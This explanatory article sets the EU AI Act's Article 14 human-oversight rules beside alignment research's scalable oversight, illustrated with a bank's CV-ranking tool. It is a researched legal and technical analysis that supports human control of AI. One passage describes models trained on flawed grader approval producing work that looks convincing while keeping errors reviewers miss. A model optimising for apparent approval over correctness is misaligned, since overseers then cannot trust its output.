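# Human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act and scalable oversight in alignment research

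## What are the two kinds of oversight?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "oversight" has two established meanings. In European Union law, human oversight means that people monitor an AI system while an organisation uses it, and can disregard its output or stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires certain systems to have features that let people do this. In technical research on AI safety, scalable oversight is the problem of how to supervise AI systems, chiefly during training, on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output unaided.

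### Two cases

A bank might use software to rank job applicants by comparing their CVs with the job description. A recruiter looks at the top five, decides that the tool has undervalued the ninth-placed applicant, who has a long career gap, and invites that person to an interview. The *Employment* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive, includes a similar example in which recruiters can review, override or add to the tool's recommendations. The tool's scores are still a primary input to the decision, and they could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. The recruiter's power to reject the ranking is human oversight in the sense of Article 14. Using that power changes who gets an interview but does not, by itself, change the tool.

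Now suppose a developer is training a language model to do long technical work, such as designing an experiment that would reveal whether another model behaves honestly. The model writes a plan, graders score it, and training makes the model more likely to produce work like the plans that score highly. But the graders can tell only whether a plan looks convincing, not whether the experiment would succeed.

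*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls work of this sort a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for evaluation and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The lack of clear criteria does little harm by itself. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably, so their scores are a sound guide for training. When human judgement is systematically flawed, approval is no longer good evidence that the work is correct, and the paper argues that training on approval then leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Scalable oversight is the attempt to score such work more accurately, for example by splitting it into parts that people can check.

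A recruiter who misjudges a ranking gets a hiring decision wrong, whereas a grader who misjudges a plan helps shape the model and whatever it later produces for anyone. The two activities nonetheless share a vocabulary. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who can override an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

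### From training to use

Both cases can involve the same language model at different stages of its development and use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build general-purpose models and turn them into products, in steps that often overlap. The simplified sequence below shows where each kind of oversight fits.

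| Stage | What happens | Oversight at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data | Neither kind, as a rule |
| Training on feedback | People or models score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards high scores | Scalable oversight |
| Release | The developer lets others download the model or reach it over the internet, and companies build products on it | Neither kind acts yet, but the maker of a high-risk product must prepare it for human oversight |
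| Use inside a product | An organisation such as the bank works with the product's output | Human oversight (Article 14) |

A language model is a network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what the model produces. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the model's task is mostly to predict the next word or word fragment. Nobody has to grade its predictions, because the data already contain the right answer.

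When a model is trained on feedback, each answer receives a score, or a grader picks the better of two answers. The developer's software then changes the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The score, label or preference from which the model learns is the training signal. It can come from people, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from another model. For mathematics and code, it can often come from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works. In a scalable oversight method, the judge is the person or model whose verdict becomes the training signal. The method aims to make that verdict accurate on tasks the judge could not assess reliably without help.

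After a model is released, companies combine it with other components. The maker of the CV-screening tool might add scoring instructions, a page where recruiters upload applications and a screen that displays the ranking. The recruiter has a ranking to reject only once the bank starts using the finished tool. Article 14 concerns this stage. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) likewise treat human oversight as a runtime practice, meaning one that takes place while a system is in use, and distinguish it from design reviews and audits.

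The two kinds of oversight overlap somewhat. Developers gather feedback on products already in use and feed it into further training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system in use and intervening to reduce its risks, and counts retraining the system as one possible intervention. Some researchers also use "scalable oversight" more broadly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to the supervision of AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions themselves, where an agent acts faster than a person can review its work. The definition above includes "chiefly" because of this broader usage, though most of the research still concerns the training signal.

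Scalable oversight belongs to alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the underlying difficulty as a gap between the objectives developers optimise a system for and the goals people have in mind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early statement of the oversight problem, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside for their owners. Asking the office workers whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but nobody can ask them after every item, so the robot has to learn the right behaviour from a few answers.

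The office workers know whether the phone is theirs, but oversight in that example is hard to scale because asking them often is impractical. In the honesty experiment, asking the graders more often would not help, because they do not know the answer. Research has moved towards this harder problem. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), by 2022 Bowman and colleagues were defining scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

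### The categories of the AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation in force since 1 August 2024, sets rules for AI according to the risks it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It regulates high-risk AI systems in Chapter III and general-purpose AI models in Chapter V.

Which chapter of the Act applies depends first on whether the technology is a model or a system. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around one or more models. The European Commission, quoting the Act's preamble, explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently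 perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products. Article 14, in Chapter III, covers systems.

The Act also distinguishes between the organisations involved. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional setting. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer. If the tool runs on a language model from a third company, that company is also a provider, because it supplies a general-purpose model. A bank that built a screening tool for its own recruiters would be both provider and deployer. In all these arrangements, the deployer has to assign the oversight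 of a high-risk system to particular people, or overseers, such as the recruiter in the first case.

In the Act, "high-risk" is a legal category based on a system's intended purpose, not on how powerful the system is. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The checklist on the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page does not include capability, and its first two questions are whether the product is an AI system and what its provider intends it for.

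Whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, as recruitment tools show. According to the European Commission, a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters is high-risk. A tool that only schedules interviews is not, because it performs a narrow procedural task and plays no part in choosing candidates. A tool that helps applicants tailor their own CVs to a vacancy is not high-risk either, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice. The same language model could power all three. A fairly simple AI system that scores applicants can be high-risk, while a far more capable one that drafts marketing copy is not. Capability does matter in Chapter V, which gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose models extra duties to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks.

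The high-risk rules start to apply to tools like the bank's on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, so they do not yet bind the bank or its supplier.

Article 14 and Chapter V of the EU AI Act might each require someone to do scalable oversight. Article 14 concerns the use of a system, but it requires the provider to design and develop the system for human oversight before a customer such as a bank buys it, and development can include training a model. Chapter V places duties on companies that train general-purpose models, and some of those duties concern risk. Whether any of these duties covers the scores from which a model learns depends on exactly what each provision requires.

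## What does Article 14 require?

Article 14 has five paragraphs. The first three cover the design of high-risk systems, the risks that oversight should reduce and the kinds of oversight measures that qualify. Paragraph 4 lists five things an overseer must be able to do, and paragraph 5 requires a check by two people for systems that identify people at a distance.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Article 14 or the articles that make it binding (8, 16 and 26). The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 therefore has the same Article 14 that the EU adopted in 2024.

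### Design, risks and measures

Under paragraph 1, the system's design, including its "human-machine interface tools", must allow natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) to oversee the system effectively during use. The interface tools would include the screen on which a recruiter sees a ranking. The Act does not define "effectively" or specify how many bad rankings a recruiter has to catch. Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective when it makes harm rarer and less severe, but Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for what is safe enough.

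Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. An employer might, for instance, misuse a tool meant for sorting applications by rejecting everyone below a certain score unread. Oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider that knows its tool marks down applicants with career gaps must therefore still address the fault under those requirements, and cannot just rely on recruiters to correct the rankings.

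Paragraph 3 allows two types of measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, such as a control for moving an applicant up the list. It can also identify a measure for the deployer (here, the employer) to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. The provider has to identify any measure of either type before it sells the system. The wording permits "either one or both", so a provider may in principle rely on one type alone.

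Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that ranks job applications for a recruiter who reads all of them needs fairly light measures. If the same tool sends rejection emails by itself, it needs stronger measures, because it has more autonomy and an unnoticed fault would do more harm. Context could matter too, since a recruiter can double-check twenty applications in an afternoon but not five thousand.

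### The five abilities, applied to CV screening

Paragraph 4, which contains most of the detail, requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things, lettered (a) to (e). The qualifier allows the form and extent of each ability to differ between products. It does not excuse a provider from ensuring effective oversight, which paragraph 1 requires without any such qualifier.

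*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of required documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers. The paper describes a system that uses another company's language model to extract information from CVs and job descriptions, score each applicant's fit and produce a shortlist, from which recruiters make the final choice. The system closely resembles the tool described earlier from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, where several of the co-authors work.

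Point (a) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor how it operates, so that they can detect and address anomalies. For the CV tool, the provider would build logs and alerts and write instructions explaining which languages and CV formats the tool handles well and which groups of applicants its tests covered. Punzi and colleagues give two examples of anomalies, the systematic rejection of candidates from certain linguistic backgrounds and unexpected shifts in the distribution of rankings. The bank's overseer reads the instructions, watches for such patterns and follows them up. If applicants with Portuguese CVs all drop to the bottom of the list in the week after the model's supplier releases an update, the overseer should be able to notice and find out why.

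Point (b) covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, in particular when a system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people take, as a ranking of applicants does. In its guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, suggests that the provider build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer then uses this mode to test and train staff. In the bank, a trainee recruiter might see a ranking with an excellent applicant near the bottom, and the bank would check whether the trainee objects. AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could lead to a real mistake. The law requires the provider only to help overseers stay aware of the bias, not to make sure they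 resist it, and whether awareness helps much is a question for experiments.

Under (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the tool calculates how similar a CV is to the job description, a recruiter could easily misread a score of 82 as an 82% chance that the applicant would do the job well. The provider should explain on the screen what the score measures and show what raised or lowered it. It could also show a counterfactual, such as the score the applicant would have had without the career gap. The recruiter can then judge whether the score rests on something relevant.

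How good the explanation can be depends partly on the company that supplies the language model. Punzi and colleagues note that a provider can apply explanation methods to an open model's internal representations, but can work only from the outputs of a closed one. The Act entitles the provider to fairly high-level documentation about the model. If the provider cannot find out why its tool produced a score, it can tell the recruiter little. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, though Punzi and colleagues warn that model suppliers usually have more bargaining power.

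The recruiter who invited the ninth-placed applicant was using the ability in (d), which is to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These are different acts, and the tool needs to support each of them:

- To avoid using the tool for an unusual vacancy, the recruiter needs a way to process applications without scores.
- To disregard or override a ranking, the recruiter must be able to see the applicants outside the top five and move them up. Punzi and colleagues suggest that the interface draw attention to what it hides by default, such as a list from which the tool has removed candidates.
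- To reverse an output, the recruiter must be able to undo its effects, for example by reinstating an applicant whom the tool has already marked as rejected.

AESIA adds that the system should record both its proposal and the person's final decision. The bank could then find out how often its recruiters disagree with the tool.

Point (e) covers intervention in the system's operation, including a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A CV-screening tool is in a safe state when scoring has stopped, no automatic messages go out, and people can still read the applications. The provider builds the control and the overseer uses it, for instance if they discover that the tool has misread a whole batch of files. A safe state is harder to describe for some other products. One of AESIA's worked examples is a smart insulin pump, and a patient who depends on a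 device may be harmed if it simply switches off.

The Act also requires providers to document an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for. Punzi and colleagues propose that providers support this assessment with tests, drills or usability studies showing that overseers can detect anomalies and then override or stop the system. They also ask which delays and workloads still leave a person enough time to intervene.

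None of the five abilities concerns the scores from which a model learns.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second person who only countersigns the first person's conclusion has not verified the match separately.

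Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Even then, Article 26(10) bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a "post-remote" system, which identifies people from material recorded earlier.

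### Who has to comply, and the fines

Article 14 is worded as a requirement for systems, so other articles determine who is responsible for meeting it. Punzi and colleagues explain that Article 8 requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the requirements of the section containing Article 14. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the consolidated text, lists the same duty first among providers' obligations. Providers must also put a system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and must demonstrate that it complies if a national authority makes a reasoned request.

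Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For the bank, competence would mean choosing someone who understands recruitment, and training would mean teaching that person how this tool works and fails. Authority would mean that the recruiter can depart from the ranking without asking a manager. Support would include enough time to look at the applications.

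*Regulating AI Agents*, a paper from March 2026, argues that the Act is fairly prescriptive about what providers must design but imposes only minimal obligations on deployers to put the oversight measures into practice. Article 26(3) partly supports this criticism, since it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the measures. But Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions. If the CV tool's instructions call for a second recruiter to read a sample of rejected applications, the bank must arrange this. A deployer's obligations therefore depend a good deal on how specific the provider's instructions are.

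Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system and sometimes to stop using it. Article 14(4)(e) gives the overseer the means to halt it but does not oblige anyone to do so. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to consider that the system may present a risk, even when used according to the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A bank may be able to meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it under financial services law.

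An employer can also take on the provider's duties without having built the system. Under Article 25, this happens if the employer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of one that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way, and would then have to meet Article 14 itself.

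Chapter XII of the Act, on penalties, sets fines for breaching Articles 16 and 26, through which Article 14 binds providers and deployers, but does not list Article 14 itself. The maximum fine for breaching either is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a banking group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a software firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. When setting a fine, authorities consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional or negligent. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. These penalty rules do not yet apply to the CV tool.

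### Overseeing a system without approving every decision

Baum and Laux distinguish human oversight under Article 14 from a requirement that a person approve whatever the system proposes. They call a person "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs without them by default but they can prevent, change or override the result.

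Small changes to the CV tool would move a recruiter from one role to the other. The recruiter is a gate if no rejection goes out until they click "approve", and a switch if rejections go out after two days unless they object. These are adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on a familiar scale of automation, but Baum and Laux argue that they give the recruiter different kinds of causal role.

They place human oversight on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and in a position to intervene in it, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A recruiter who must approve each of an AI tool's decisions, but clicks "approve" without reading them, is in the loop but is not overseeing the tool.

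Baum and Laux compare Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people, and lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the decision chain. A perfunctory click could satisfy its wording. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which depends on whether the person was prepared and able to intervene. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run arrangement under Article 14, in which no one approves individual decisions, may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to require.

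The wording of Article 14 fits their categories well, although they do not offer the categories as an interpretation of the Act's terms. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, but does not require them to do any of it for every output. Paragraph 5 requires people to confirm each biometric match before anyone acts on it, and introduces this requirement with the words "in addition". The addition would make little sense if paragraphs 1 to 4 already required approval of every output.

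But the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the bank cannot choose between the two laws and may have to satisfy both. It is also unclear which step in the hiring process Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, and Baum and Laux leave open how far that reasoning extends to other scores and rankings.

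By contrast, AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions. In its examples, a doctor validates each insulin dose and an official validates each award of public aid. The guide does not particularly recommend human-on-the-loop arrangements for such systems, because the harm to someone's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

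This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "human on the loop". AESIA uses the term for someone who reviews an action after the system has carried it out. Baum and Laux also use it for someone who watches in real time and can stop an output before it takes effect, which largely answers the worry about irreversible harm. The disagreement is also about how much a required approval is worth. For an insulin dose, where a mistake can injure the patient within hours, AESIA's caution seems right. For thousands of job applications, the risk of rubber-stamping is greater, and a required approval might add very little. Approval alone does not satisfy Article 14 in either case, since a recruiter who approves each ranking still needs the understanding, explanations and controls listed in paragraph 4. The law firm Arthur Cox also reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human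 involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

In practice, one person often has both roles. The bank's recruiter plays a necessary part in the hiring decision by choosing whom to interview, and also checks the ranking for faults. Baum and Laux warn that someone who works through a tool all day may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having a different person review patterns across many decisions. At the bank, someone outside the recruitment team might check each month whether applicants with career gaps are consistently scoring low.

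Some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. Nobody can veto a car's emergency braking as it happens, but a person can set how sensitive the brakes are beforehand and revise the setting with experience. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement. It matters most for AI agents. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the main problem with paragraph 4 is that it relies on a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents in practice. Baum and colleagues respond that limits set in advance can be compatible with the abilities in paragraph 4. They argue that if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough by itself, the effectiveness requirement obliges providers to design agents so that people can set such limits.

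### The draft European standard

Much of what Article 14 leaves general may eventually come from a technical standard. European standards bodies are preparing one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a draft. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market, and is not specific to any sector. The table of contents that the German standards body published with DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into three categories:

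| Category in the draft | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Someone examines last month's rankings for signs of bias |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The tool warns the recruiter when scores shift suddenly, and the recruiter investigates |
| Continuous monitoring | A recruiter follows the tool's output as it appears |

None of the three category names refers to approving each output, so on this point the draft looks closer to Baum and Laux than to AESIA. The draft also has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as with the emergency brakes. Other clauses cover how much time a person has to react, and overload, such as when a recruiter receives more alerts than they can handle in a working day.

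Several parts of the draft closely match the wording of Article 14. It has separate clauses on the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state. The section on automation bias covers testing for it as well as awareness, which goes beyond the Act's "remain aware". Other clauses cover the conditions under which a provider can leave measures to the deployer, and limits related to the remaining risk. These could narrow the freedom that paragraph 3 seems to give providers. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of blocking unreviewed matches and ways to keep the reviewers independent of one another.

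DIN published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. It lists the document as a draft standard, so providers that follow it are not presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. They will gain that presumption if the EU cites the finished version in its Official Journal, which would make it a harmonised standard.

The Spanish guide already needs some updating. When AESIA revised it in December 2025, it said the future standard for logging, transparency and human oversight would be part 1 of the same series. By May 2026, part 1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, and human oversight now has its own part. AESIA has said it will revise the guide to take account of the Digital Omnibus.

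The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 14 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave compliance to later guidelines.

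## Which systems does Article 14 cover, and from when?

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, and as of December 2026 it does not yet apply to any of them. A system can be high-risk either because it belongs to a product whose safety the EU already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. Article 14 starts to apply to systems for the listed uses on 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

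### Regulated products

The product route, in Article 6(1), depends on Annex I, which lists EU laws on the safety of toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices and other goods. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) divide Article 6(1) into two conditions, both of which must be met. First, the system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an organisation other than the manufacturer checks the product.

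An AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's example of the second case is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a malfunction could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that plans the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if a failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

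The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted after the Commission published this draft, put a similar distinction into the Act. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or another purpose unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The two heating examples should therefore keep the same classifications under the amended text. The Omnibus also excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

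Most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to high-risk systems in products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. The EU is to put equivalent requirements into the laws for each sector, so the emergency brakes in Baum and Laux's example would come under vehicle law. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B too, and the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk rules. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an AI-controlled factory robot may then face oversight rules much like Article 14 under that regulation.

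The rules could also change for Section A products, such as the insulin pump in AESIA's guide. The European Parliament and Council allow the Commission to limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### Listed uses

The other route, in Article 6(2), applies to systems listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed in each area are high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, they include scoring exams, sorting CVs and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan.

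A small difference in purpose can determine whether software is high-risk. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that assesses only companies, from their balance sheets and accounts, is not, because the creditworthiness entry in Annex III concerns natural persons. The European Commission would also exclude checks on an owner who backs a loan to their company, since the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

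Article 6(3) contains an exception for systems that are on the list but pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, as the interview-scheduling tool does.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
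- It performs a preparatory task.

The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory. It adds that the exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to automatically evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. The bank's CV-ranking tool produces a specific evaluation and profiles people, so it does not qualify. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before selling the system and must register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

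A high-risk system remains high-risk when a person checks its output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. A tool for ranking job applicants still has that purpose when a recruiter approves every ranking. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason its system is not high-risk.

Human work can still be relevant to the exception. If recruiters have already assessed every applicant and a tool only tidies the wording of their notes, their assessments help to show that the tool merely improves a completed activity.

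Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into small parts. One module might extract work histories from CVs, a second compare them with the vacancy and a third rank the applicants. Under the draft, the modules count as a single system if their combined output materially influences the decision, even if the first module alone would qualify for the exception.

### Is a powerful chatbot or agent high-risk?

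A chatbot is high-risk only if its provider intends it for a listed use or it is part of a regulated product. Being powerful enough to prove difficult theorems does not by itself make it high-risk.

Providers sell general-purpose chatbots for almost anything, so a customer could ask one to rank job applicants even if the provider never designed it to do that. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. The whole system would then be high-risk.

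The exclusion also has to be credible. Terms of service that forbid using a chatbot for recruitment would not help a provider whose website shows a recruiter shortlisting candidates with it. The instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation must all describe the same limits. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and says this may set a demanding standard. It notes that many providers explicitly advertise their products for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions.

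Paragraph 12 is open to challenge. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, and the draft separates this from foreseeable misuse. Yet paragraph 12 would base that purpose partly on what is feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities. Capability would then matter indirectly, because a more capable chatbot can do more of the tasks in Annex III. A provider could argue that not mentioning recruitment does not mean it intends to supply a recruitment tool.

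The argument is weaker for a provider that advertises its chatbot for every kind of office work, because that includes recruitment. Without a rule of this kind, such a provider could profit from high-risk uses and leave the legal duties to its customers. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If the bank becomes a provider itself by using the chatbot to rank applicants, the amended Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to help it, for example by describing known failure modes and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The bank might then have little help from the original provider in ensuring that recruiters can interpret the chatbot's rankings.

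The same test applies to AI agents. An agent that books business travel is not high-risk, no matter how many steps it takes without human help. If several agents collect applications, score them and send rejections, the European Commission would assess them together, because their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

These answers could still change, because the guidelines are not final. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives their legal deadline as 2 February 2026. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported a draft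 template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but no final classification guidelines.

### Why the dates moved

The Act originally set different starting dates for the two groups, and the Omnibus postponed both.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), such as ranking CVs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

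The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for the listed uses would have started to apply. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that the technical standards and other guidance were late, and that member states were late in setting up the required national authorities. They considered that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs more than was justified.

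The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed both that date and an extension to August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first harmonised standard for the Act, on providers' quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

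The new dates are fixed, so Article 14 will start to apply even if its standard is not ready. Providers would then have to work out for themselves how to comply, without a presumption of conformity. They also need to start before the deadline, because a system must meet the requirements when they put it on the market. For example, a company that plans to launch a CV tool in January 2028 has to design the controls and test them with recruiters during 2027.

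### Systems already on the market

Many high-risk systems will be on the market before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the rules apply to these older systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date, which for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. The original text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, and paragraph 449 of the draft guidelines still describes that date.

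The protection covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If a company lawfully sells its first copy of a CV tool in November 2027, the European Parliament and Council would let it keep selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid changing the design afterwards.

It may be difficult to decide whether a software update is a significant change in design. Companies update their products often, and a CV-screening tool may depend on a language model that its supplier replaces every few months. Changing a button's colour would hardly count as significant, but a new model that scores applicants differently might well. If a change is significant, the provider has to comply in full, including with the conformity assessment.

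Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Under Article 14, a private bank could therefore keep using an old, unaltered CV tool indefinitely, while a city council would have to make the same tool compliant by that date. A separate rule covers AI components of certain large EU information systems that were on the market before 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission, these components must comply by the end of 2030.

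### "In force" and "applicable"

Article 14 is in force, meaning it is part of EU law, but it is not yet applicable, meaning people do not yet have to comply with it. The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates. Its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, its chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the remaining rules since 2 August 2026.

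As of December 2026, the EU has therefore adopted a binding requirement for human oversight, but employers do not yet have to comply with it. If the bank's recruiters cannot override their CV tool today, neither the bank nor its supplier is breaching Article 14, and no authority can fine them under it. They may still be breaking other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

The AI Act is in force, and the Omnibus did not abolish its oversight requirement. The Commission has proposed treating many chatbots as high-risk, but the Act does not explicitly say that they are. From 2 December 2027, CV-ranking tools in the EU must allow human oversight, although Article 111 exempts older tools whose design has not changed significantly.

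## Can people do what Article 14 asks of them?

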